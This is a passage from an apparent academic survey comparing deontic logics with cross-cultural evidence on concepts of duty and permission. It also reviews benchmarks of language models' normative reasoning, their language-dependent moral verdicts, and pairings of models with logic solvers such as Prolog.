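A reasonable compromise would be to vote on the ranking rules in advance and use arguments to decide individual cases. People would then know what they were agreeing to, and the machine could still explain each decision. Permanent minorities would need further protection, such as a few norms that no ranking can override. For those norms, at least, strict priority seems better than allowing them to be traded off against other norms.

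None of these methods has had a serious test. Liao and colleagues work through invented examples and report no trial with people or with the norms of actual communities. They write that the shortcomings of any method for resolving moral conflicts are still difficult to evaluate. Alcaraz notes that the advisor often performs poorly in large, uncertain environments, combines its approach with reinforcement learning, and tests the combination on simulated taxis. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts arguments from data, which could save stakeholders some of the work of writing them.

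A test of cultural disagreement would need norms from members of at least two communities, written in terms that each community recognises. Researchers would then have to ask those people whether they accept the advisor's recommendations, especially when these favour another community's norms over their own.

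## Do people in different cultures share the concepts these logics formalise?

Asking two communities whether they accept an advisor's recommendations assumes that both mean roughly the same by "must" and "may". Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have collected much relevant evidence, though very little of it with deontic logic in mind. Most of it concerns which norms people hold and how they rank them. The structure of people's normative concepts is harder to study, because people can agree on a verdict and still reason with different concepts, as Prabhākara and Kumārila did about the śyena.

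### Which norms, and which comes first?

The content of norms is known to vary across cultures. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 everyday norms in 90 societies. About 25,000 people rated how appropriate behaviours were in particular settings, such as an office or a park. Societies whose morality emphasises care and liberty had more permissive norms overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but were stricter about behaviour that bothers other people. A programmer could handle most of this variation with a separate list of norms for each society. To derive those lists from the ratings, someone would have to decide how inappropriate an act must be to count as forbidden.

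People in different cultures also weigh the same considerations differently. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) compares what influences moral decisions among speakers of six languages. Morality mattered most in all six, but sacred values had more influence on Hindi and Arabic speakers, politeness on Chinese speakers, and the role of the person acting on Spanish speakers. In a 1992 study of conflicts between duties, Joan Miller and David Bersoff asked Indians and Americans about cases such as stealing a train ticket to bring the rings to a best friend's wedding. Indians put the duty to the friend first much more often than Americans did.

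The largest study of priorities is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a driverless car should kill when it could not stop. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

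Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were.

| Cluster | Countries it includes | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | closest to the overall pattern |
| Eastern | Japan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and others | weaker preference for sparing the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France and others | weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, stronger preference for sparing women and the physically fit |

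These are mostly differences in the strength of a preference, and a single logic with rankings could represent all three clusters. But the respondents were self-selected internet users interested in driverless cars, and many were young, educated men, so a country's average may poorly represent its older or poorer inhabitants. The website also made respondents choose one group over the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later added the option of treating both groups equally, most people took it when the groups differed in features such as age or sex. If someone believed that a car must never compare lives by age, the original format recorded that prohibition as a weak preference for one side or the other.

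### Does every language have "ought"?

The legal scholar John Mikhail makes the strongest claim that people share the structure of deontic logic. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he proposes that humans have an innate moral faculty, comparable to the language faculty that linguists such as Noam Chomsky postulate. Part of his evidence is that every natural language seems to have words or phrases for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". He adds that these concepts fit into a square of opposition, like the one in standard deontic logic (SDL). Other evidence includes young children's use of intentions to judge acts and the near-universal prohibition of murder. Mikhail calls the total support "at least modest" and says that none of the evidence is conclusive.

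Even if the claim about vocabulary is right, the square doesn't follow from it. Sanskrit has words for commanding, permitting and forbidding, and Mīmāṃsā authors used them while denying that a prohibition is a duty to refrain. A dictionary can show that a language has three terms, but someone has to study the inferences its speakers draw to find out whether they treat the terms as interdefinable. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* raises a different objection, that Mikhail has not shown how the mental processes he describes produce an "ought". Recognising an act as intentional battery, for example, is not the same as judging that nobody should do it.

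The linguist Heiko Narrog looked for grammatical markers of obligation, such as English "must", in 200 languages from many different families. *Narrog (2010, 2012) Deontic Necessity Typology* reports that 131 of them have one. The other 69 may still express obligation with ordinary nouns, verbs or adjectives, so the lack of a marker is not evidence that their speakers lack the concept.

Narrog found markers of strong obligation (like "must") in 60 languages and of weak obligation (like "should") in 62, and 44 languages had markers of more than one type. SDL has only one obligation operator, O, so it would need the same sort of extension to separate what you must do from what you should do as it needs for acts beyond the call of duty.

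Languages differ in which parts of a modal word's meaning are fixed and which depend on context. Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Guo distinguish a modal word's force, such as necessity or possibility, from its flavour, such as what the rules allow or what the evidence suggests. English "must" has a fixed force but a variable flavour, since it can express a duty ("you must pay") or a guess ("you must be tired"). In St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, modal words have a fixed flavour but a variable force, so the same deontic word can express an obligation or a permission, and listeners work out which from the context. This is no more evidence that St'át'imcets speakers confuse duties with permissions than "must" is evidence that English speakers confuse duties with guesses. But a program that translated each modal word into one operator would often get St'át'imcets speakers' norms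 wrong.

Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals*, found that if a language has a dedicated word for any kind of impossibility, it has one for what is forbidden. Their computer model reproduces this pattern if they assume that talking about rules is especially useful. This is only weak support for logics that give prohibition its own operator, because a common and convenient word can still be definable from others, as "bachelor" is from "unmarried" and "man".

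### Doubts about translation

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality* (2006) that all languages have words for "good", "bad" and "do", but many have none that matches "morality". Researchers usually begin cross-cultural comparisons by asking about "morality", and she objects that this imposes an English concept on their data. She proposes describing each culture's concepts with about sixty simple ones that every language can express. Her list includes "can", "if" and "not" but leaves out "ought".

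Wierzbicka puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people have a concept they have no word for, because that claim is impossible to disprove. The rule is fair, but it may not exclude obligation. Her basic words can express "if someone does not do this, this someone does something bad", which is close to Alan Ross Anderson's definition of duty as what avoids a violation. A language could therefore lack a basic word for "ought" and still express something that behaves much like O.

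The anthropologist Richard Shweder disagrees with Wierzbicka about how far the doubt should go. In *Understanding souls* (2013), he notes that she suspects even "loyalty" of being ethnocentric, whereas most researchers in comparative ethics, himself included, assume that moral obligation is a universal idea. That assumption is plausible, but researchers who build it into a questionnaire cannot use the answers to confirm it.

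*Is Normative Ethics Richer?*, a blog post by Hipkapi, raises a related doubt by arguing that the Indian words *uchit* and *anuchit* mean something like "appropriate" and "inappropriate" and don't work like "ought" and "ought not". It contrasts Western ethics, which looks for a procedure to decide what is right, with Indian traditions that teach people how to act. This may well be true of everyday words, and appropriateness comes in degrees, whereas the operator O does not. But it can't be true of Indian thought as a whole, since Mīmāṃsā authors spent some two thousand years working out exactly what the Vedas command.

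Even within English, the word "moral" is hard to define. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, describes how philosophers tried for decades to say what separates moral rules from etiquette, religion or prudence. Some said moral rules must apply to everyone alike, others that they must override all other rules, and no proposal won general agreement. One test case was the Navajo, whose rules of conduct John Ladd described in a 1957 study as largely self-interested, which meant that on some definitions they had no morality.

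Deontic logicians can avoid this dispute because the obligation operator O covers parking rules as well as murder, but psychologists who compare *moral* judgements across cultures can't. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a comparison of Chinese and American participants, starts from the premise that the ordinary concept of immoral behaviour differs between East and West. In 2015, Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants tended to apply their everyday word for "immoral" to uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, while Westerners applied theirs to harmful acts, such as killing. The Chinese participants obviously did not think killing was acceptable; they used the word for a different part of what is forbidden. A researcher who translated it as "immoral" and counted the answers would mistake what was mainly a difference in vocabulary for a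 moral disagreement.

### Helping in India and the United States

The study that bears most directly on the concept of duty is *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States* (Miller, Bersoff and Harwood, 1990). It asked 400 Indian and American adults and children about people who failed to help someone whose need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. The person in need was the agent's child for a third of the participants, a best friend for another third, and a stranger for the rest.

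Indians tended to regard helping as a moral duty in all these situations, including a stranger's minor need. Americans mostly agreed when a life was at stake, or when a parent ignored a child's moderately serious need. In the other cases, Americans tended to see helping as the agent's own decision.

There are two ways to understand this. The first is that both groups have the same concepts but draw the line between duty and supererogation in different places. Let *h* stand for "you help" and *m* for "a stranger has a minor need". The typical Indian participant accepts O(*h*/*m*). The typical American rejects it, but can still think it better to help. One logic with a ranking of acceptable worlds can express both views, so the difference lies in what each group considers obligatory rather than in the logic.

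On the second interpretation, Indians and Americans mean different things by "duty". Miller's research treats a duty as fully moral if it holds regardless of local rules and other people may legitimately enforce it. Talmudic law separates these two features in its positive commandments. If Indians generally thought of helping in this way, as something people must do although nobody may penalise them for failing, and Americans had no such category, the two groups' concepts of duty would differ in structure.

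The published results easily fit the first reading. Americans who call a life-saving rescue a duty evidently have a concept of a duty to help, but they apply it to fewer cases. To support the second reading, researchers would have to ask separately whether helping is binding, whether others may demand it, whether it earns credit and whether failing to help deserves blame, and find that the answers combine differently in the two countries.

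### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Psychologists have directly tested "ought implies can", a principle of deontic logic under which nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The Anderson–Kanger reduction, Islamic law and the 2025 Mīmāṃsā logic each include some version of it.

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments. In one, participants read about a man who sees a girl drowning in a pond when nobody else is near. Half read that he could swim to her, and half read that a sudden paralysis in his legs prevented him. All then chose one of four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able".

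- When Michael could swim, 83% said he was obligated and able.
- When he was paralysed, 78% said he was obligated but unable.

The result was much the same when Michael had been paralysed since birth, so participants cannot have meant a duty he had before he lost the use of his legs. They did not blame the paralysed Michael for the girl's death.

Other experiments make the answer less clear. Buckwalter's *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice* describes one by Chituc and colleagues about a man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema at six but can no longer get there in time. People tended to agree that he still ought to be there by six if he had deliberately wasted the time, but to disagree if his car had broken down. Their "ought" judgements correlated with blame but not with ability, so they may have used the word partly to criticise him.

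Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that Buckwalter and Turri's design was faulty. In a similar story about a promise and a car accident, most people again chose "obligated but unable". But when they asked the question differently, most people said that the character was "not obligated because" of the inability. Buckwalter takes this to mean that "ought" does not strictly entail "can", although people often infer one from the other. Kurthy and colleagues conclude that obligation does depend on ability. Since changing the answer options can reverse the majority, neither side can be sure what the concept contains. English speakers also seem to accept that "must" implies "can" more readily than that "ought" does.

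The finding about blame is more robust, and it poses a problem for some logics. ʿAbd al-Jabbār's definition ties obligation to blame, so it implies that the paralysed Michael has no obligation, yet most participants said he had one and excused him. A logic that fits their judgements would need to distinguish violating a duty from deserving blame for it. The participants evidently thought that one of the five categories applied to Michael, though Ibn Ḥazm's followers could answer that none does, because a paralysed man has no choice.

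There is little cross-cultural evidence on this principle. Except for a comparison by Pascale Willemsen, the experiments that Buckwalter reviews took place in the United States with English speakers. In Willemsen's comparison, both English and German speakers were sometimes willing to say that people were obligated to keep promises they could not keep, though English speakers blamed them more. The two languages and the philosophical traditions behind them are closely related, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

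### Do intentions matter everywhere?

The purpose of an act matters in a Kantian logic of maxims but not in SDL. In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested how much intentions matter to people's moral judgements in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two Western ones. Participants in all ten societies heard similar stories about harm done on purpose or by accident. The weight they gave to intention varied widely, and in some cases it made no difference to how wrong they judged the act.

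If this is right, a logic of maxims would suit some populations much better than others, and Mikhail's evidence from children's use of intentions would be less universal than it looks. The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the method in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, published by Cognition and Culture. Using the same story everywhere makes the answers comparable, but there is room for doubt because listeners fill in what a story leaves out, and they may do so differently. The result is still the best evidence so far that populations differ in which features of an act matter under their norms.

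### Learned texts and ordinary judgement

None of these studies tested the logics that scholars have drawn from Sanskrit, Arabic or Hebrew texts, and it isn't obvious that they should have. Kumārila wrote for people trained to interpret the Vedas. An Indian student's answer that one must help a stranger doesn't show whether elective duties are a third kind of command. Most Hindus have probably never needed to ask whether an honest person fulfils a duty or only avoids a sanction.

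The best-documented gap between scholars and everyone else is a Western one. Philosophers have defended "ought implies can" as common sense, and G. E. Moore held that one cannot say a person ought to do what is physically impossible. Yet most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Michael ought to do something he physically could not do. If philosophers can be so wrong, or at least so incomplete, about how people in their own society talk, a logic based on medieval jurists is an even less reliable guide to how people in Cairo or Jerusalem reason today.

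Moral reasoning also differs within countries. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States. In both countries, religiously orthodox people reasoned more in terms of divinity, and progressive people more in terms of individual autonomy. Large surveys usually group people by country or language, which hides such divisions. For example, "Hindi speakers" include Muslims and atheists, and "Arabic speakers" include Christians.

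The texts still matter despite this gap. An observant Jew who is unsure whether a rule applies may ask a rabbi and accept the answer, even if it goes against their first reaction. That person treats the scholar's logic as part of the tradition and defers to it, much as most citizens leave the details of tax law to accountants. A machine that gives religious advice should therefore probably follow the scholar's logic, but one that predicts whether its owner's neighbours will take offence should use the neighbours' own concepts, even where these differ from the texts.

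### What would show that one logic fits better?

A logic is a theory of which conclusions follow from which premises, so a study of whether two cultures share its concepts would have to test the inferences people draw. Comparing their verdicts is not enough, because a flexible logic with suitable norms and rankings can reproduce almost any set of verdicts, including those of all three country clusters in the Moral Machine experiment. Researchers would first need to find norms that both populations accept, and then ask about conclusions that follow from those norms in one logic but not in another.

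| Proposed inference | Valid in | Not valid in |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is forbidden, so people have a duty not to lie | SDL | Mīmāṃsā and Talmudic logics |
| Returning the car is obligatory, so it is permitted | SDL | the Mīmāṃsā logic of permission |
| You must mail the letter, so you must mail it or burn it | SDL, logics that rank worlds | Maṇḍana's logic |
| Michael cannot save the girl, so he has no duty to | the Anderson–Kanger reduction | SDL, which has no symbol for "cannot" |

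Researchers could use indirect questions, since asking people whether they accept each inference would not work. Someone may reject the third because it is a strange thing to say, even if it is true, as Castañeda argued in defence of SDL. The first probably sounds trivial in English whatever people's concepts are. To test the first, researchers could ask whether a person who never lies earns credit or merely stays out of trouble, then check whether the answer changes when the same rule is worded as "be truthful". If it changed among people raised in one tradition but not another, that would be evidence that their concepts differ in structure.

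The questions would need to come from speakers of each language rather than from a translated English questionnaire. Each logic would then have to predict answers to cases that were not used to choose its norms or rankings, because otherwise the logic with the most adjustable parts would always fit best. The differences between populations would also have to be larger than differences within them, such as those between orthodox and progressive people in the same city.

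No published study seems to have done this for any pair of deontic logics. Willemsen's study comes closest, because it tested a single disputed principle with speakers of two languages. The clearest difference between the two groups was in how much they blamed people.

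## How well do language models reason about obligations, and whose obligations do they apply?

Researchers have already tested language models on several inferences on which deontic logics differ. These tests measure whether a model draws the right conclusions from given norms, not whether it knows which norms a community holds. The two abilities are separate, since a model could know every rule about the Sabbath and still make mistakes about what follows from them, or reason perfectly from rules that nobody accepts.

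### From "must" to "may"

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models 640 short problems about obligation and permission, using eleven patterns of inference. Each problem has a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and a conclusion, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting". The model has to decide whether the conclusion follows.

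GPT-4o did best, giving the expected answer to 84% of the problems without help and to 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. Asking it to reason step by step hardly helped (85%). Its results on four of the patterns follow.

| Inference | Expected answer | No examples | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is obligatory, so it is permitted | valid | 57% | 82% | 78% |
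| It is not permitted, so it is not obligatory | valid | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| It is not permitted, so it is obligatory not to | valid | 72% | 90% | 32% |
| You must mail the letter, so you must mail it or burn it | invalid | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The first two inferences are contrapositives, like "if A, then B" and "if not B, then not A", so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the second every time and the first little more than half the time. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 82% and 38%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 contradicted itself in similar ways when "must" and "might" concerned facts rather than duties.

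The wording explains some of the mistakes. Ozeki and colleagues expressed permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". When given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so, because it took the phrase to mean that the act is optional. Many English speakers would read it the same way, and Ibn Ḥazm also used "permitted" in a sense that excludes the obligatory. If the five phrases were equally common, this one would appear in a fifth of the problems. It could then account for nearly all the mistakes GPT-4o still made after seeing examples (18%), but for less than half of those it made without them (43%).

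GPT-4o is also inconsistent if "can choose to" is read as "optional". "You cannot choose to" then means that the act is either forbidden or required, so "you are not obliged to" does not follow. GPT-4o accepted that inference every time when it was given no examples.

The third inference depends on whether a prohibition is the same as a duty to refrain. Ozeki and colleagues count it as valid, which it is in standard deontic logic (SDL) but not in the Mīmāṃsā and Talmudic logics. There is no reason to think that GPT-4o rejected it for Kumārila's reasons. When given no examples, the model accepted the inference every time when the sentences matched common sense, but only 45% of the time when they contradicted it. Still, the test would give the same low score to a careless model and to one that consistently used a different concept of prohibition.

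For three patterns containing "or", the expected answers follow ordinary intuition and contradict SDL. Ross's inference about the letter counts as invalid, and so does the step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance". The free-choice step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan" counts as valid. These patterns make up 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that applied SDL perfectly would score 75%, well below GPT-4o.

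They also account for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's improvement when it was given examples. One of those examples was the mailed or burned letter, with the expected answer. The rise to 97% therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o could learn the researchers' convention about "or" from examples. A designer might likewise be able to teach a model the Talmudic treatment of prohibitions with a few solved examples, though this benchmark did not test that.

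### Newer models follow the textbook

All five models were old by 2026 standards. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 200 problems, some of which were about duties and permissions. The table shows how often the models gave the everyday answer on problems where SDL gives the opposite one.

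| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | no | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | yes | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | yes | 16.3% | 38.3% |

The main change is that reasoning models give the textbook-logic answer much more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the model is for. Castañeda, who defended Ross's inference as true but odd, would agree with the reasoning models on the first row. The third row, which tests whether "you may do it" implies "you may refrain", is more relevant to other traditions. The inference fails in SDL because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. It is valid in Ibn Ḥazm's table because nobody incurs a sanction for omitting a permitted act. A reasoning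 model that answers "no" is using SDL's sense of "may" without being told to.

Instructions only partly changed this. Across all the problems where the everyday and textbook answers differ, including some about facts, the model gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday answer 9% of the time. This rose to 49% when the prompt told it to answer as people naturally would. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, it gave the textbook answer 97% of the time. The limited shift toward everyday answers suggests that simply asking a model to reason in Kumārila's logic may not work well, although that logic is written down as axioms, whereas "what people would naturally infer" is vague.

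The "everyday" answers come from the literature in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues have not yet checked them against a large sample of people. The study used openly downloadable models, mostly from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It did not retest the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", so newer models may still contradict themselves there.

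Another 2026 test had more favourable results. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle from psychology. Suppose the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and each of four cards shows one half of a case (blood, no blood, gloves or no gloves), with the other half on the back. To find violations, you have to turn over "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards when the rule is an abstract one about letters and numbers, but people do better when the rule is about what someone must do.

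All nine models showed the same difference, of 5 to 41 percentage points. Three of the four reasoning models got at least 97% of the "must" problems right without examples. The word "must" may not have caused the difference, because the abstract rules paired things at random, while gloves have an obvious connection with blood. A test with arbitrary "must" rules would separate the two explanations. Still, these models' ability to tell which facts to check is encouraging for a machine that monitors compliance.

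### Whose verdicts?

In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 94% of problems with sensible content, but to only 72% of those with premises that contradict common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Most of the other models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Common sense differs between communities, so a model may reason less reliably from a community's norms if they are unusual in its training data, even if someone states them in full.

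*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, learned from 1.75 million of them, mostly made by educated crowd workers in the United States. General-purpose models learn from far more varied text, but they don't reproduce the full range of human opinion. On the Moral Machine's dilemmas about driverless cars, larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception. If 60% of respondents would spare the younger group, a model that always spares it matches the majority but leaves out the views of the other 40%. The models' answers also match those of some language communities much better than others.

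The most detailed of these comparisons, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), tested 13 models on two sets of dilemmas. One set contained 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the other contained 1,048 cases adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgement. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but took their side in Chinese.

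Li and colleagues tested whether such changes came from the language of the story or the language in which the model reasoned. They ran nine models on all four combinations, including English stories with Chinese reasoning.

- Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of people a model blamed by about 7 percentage points on average.
- Changing the language of the story moved it by about 3.5 points.
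- Individual verdicts changed more often than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On the worse of the two sets, 16% of the steadiest model's verdicts changed and 37% of the least steady model's.

The researchers also estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, equality and loyalty influenced each model. The order of importance was similar in both languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The main difference was how readily the models blamed anyone, so they seem to have applied a different threshold for calling an act wrong in each language. However, other language models had rated the stories for these considerations, so the estimates depend partly on the accuracy of those ratings.

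Using Chinese did not clearly make the models more like Chinese people. The models blamed the person in about 30% of the Chinese cases, compared with 50% in the human answers, and most became even more lenient when they read and reasoned in Chinese. The human figure is approximate because Li and colleagues converted it from the "right choices" in the original test. They also told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards. This reduced the difference between the languages but did not remove it, so naming a culture in the prompt is an unreliable way to get that culture's verdicts.

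*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) extends the comparison to nine languages. The models' ratings of how acceptable an act was differed most between languages when a story hinted that an institution might fail but left the outcome open. When the story said that the institution had failed, the differences shrank to the level found in purely personal dilemmas. The models were most permissive in Hindi, which did not have the worst corruption score. This counts against the idea that models are more permissive in the languages of more corrupt countries, where people may have to get round their institutions. The results suggest that stating the facts of a case explicitly would remove some of the variation, whatever its cause.

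People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked both to write the moral of a story. For one Dutch story, GPT-4o's Swedish answer was that justice may require taking the law into one's own hands when the system fails. A human reader wrote that even a moral police officer may commit a crime to protect a loved one. Both answers excuse the same act, but the model's appeals to justice and the human's to love. A single example can't show which reason is typical.

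In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine writing in news stories, answers to questions, fiction and personal advice. The models used fewer words of obligation than people in every comparison, and the gap was widest for "should", "have to" and "had to". Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal prose in the models' training data, though it might also seem to fit the models' leniency about blame. A user may feel less obliged after a model's advice than after a friend's.

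Most of these studies use language as a stand-in for culture, which hides religious differences among speakers of the same language, just as it does in surveys of people.

### From opinions to duties

Critics of learned morality say that even if a model could predict perfectly what every community thinks, its predictions would not show what anyone ought to do. Olson cites this argument from a 2022 paper by Talat and colleagues and from his own earlier work. It applies a familiar point in philosophy, that statements about what is the case do not by themselves imply what ought to be the case.

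1. Most of the people in the data think it is wrong to keep a borrowed car past the agreed time. (learned from the data)
2. Whatever most of these people think is wrong is forbidden. (premise)
3. Keeping a borrowed car past the agreed time is forbidden. (from 1 and 2)

More data can make line 1 more accurate, but it cannot justify line 2. Even a survey asking whether people accept line 2 would produce only another statement about what people think. Line 2 is also doubtful, because majorities have approved of slavery, and an observant Jew has little reason to accept the views of American crowd workers about the Sabbath. Olson concludes that designers have to supply moral axioms and a method of reasoning from them, because a system cannot learn morality from examples alone.

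Axioms also come from somebody's opinions. Olson himself says that most systems of this kind encode human moral intuition. When an engineer writes O *r*, meaning that you ought to return the car, the system contains no better evidence for it than the engineer's belief. Writing a belief as a formula doesn't make it true, and this belief comes from one person, whereas Delphi's data came from many. Olson tries to avoid this problem with his Kantian logic, but its verdicts still depend on the facts and descriptions that people supply, as in the case of Karli's false promise.

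The objection is sound, but it shows only that every system needs at least one moral premise that its data can't justify. This doesn't favour written axioms over learning. The advantage of a written axiom is that people can read and dispute it. In a trained model, line 2 is usually an unstated assumption, built in when somebody chose whose judgements to collect.

The objection also doesn't apply to every use of a learned model. A machine that warns a traveller which gestures will offend the hosts needs only line 1, and learning from people's judgements is the right way to get it. A machine needs line 2 when it gives its own verdict or acts on one.

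### What a logic and a language model add to each other

The best evidence on combining them comes from law and company policy. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about American taxes, airline baggage, immigration appeals and housing law. Models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which a solver ran to get the answer. These are GPT-5.2's scores on the hardest problems.

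| Task | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Amount of tax owed | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about tax | 25.8 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Immigration appeals | 58.3 | 51.5 | 37.6 |
| Housing law | 17.4 | 33.4 | 41.1 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give a score out of 100 that averages performance on the two possible answers. Prolog with examples did clearly better than answering directly on baggage fees and housing law. The other differences between those two columns are within the margin of error.

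Many of the Prolog programs ran without errors but gave a wrong answer because the model had misread the rule or the case. Prolog also failed to produce any answer more often than direct answering, which was more often wrong. For a tax adviser, a missing answer is usually better than a wrong one because somebody will notice that it is missing.

Letting models search the rules can also help. In a follow-up, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a file that models could search with ordinary computer tools. On the hard problems about the amount of tax owed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, but that of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so it might do even better with it on. Despite the name "deontic reasoning", both studies mostly test whether a model can find and apply the right clause, and a task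 such as calculating a baggage fee doesn't depend on whether "forbidden" means "obligatory not to".

Where such questions do matter, a logic provides consistency that training has not reliably produced. A theorem prover working in SDL can't accept "not permitted, so not obligatory" and reject its contrapositive, because each is provable from the other. The designer can also choose the logic, and can stop it from treating prohibitions as duties to refrain by deleting a line from the definitions. A language model may return to its usual reading regardless of the prompt.

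A language model can supply the inputs that a logic has to take as given. It can read a contract and draft the formulas, or recognise that an envelope of cash for an official is a bribe in one setting and a customary gift in another. When a proof fails, it can suggest a missing premise, as GPT-4o did for Farjami and colleagues in the case of the feverish patient. But its own moral leanings can influence each of these steps. If the language of the conversation determines whether the model calls the envelope a gift or a bribe, the theorem prover will still derive a valid conclusion from either description.

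Members of a community could limit this by approving the formulas in advance, so that the model describes only the facts of each case. In Li and colleagues' study, the language of the reasoning had about twice the effect of the language of the story. Fixed formulas might therefore remove the larger source of variation, because the theorem prover would do the moral reasoning instead of the model. The model would still have to read the story, and the words it chose to describe the facts could affect which norm applies.
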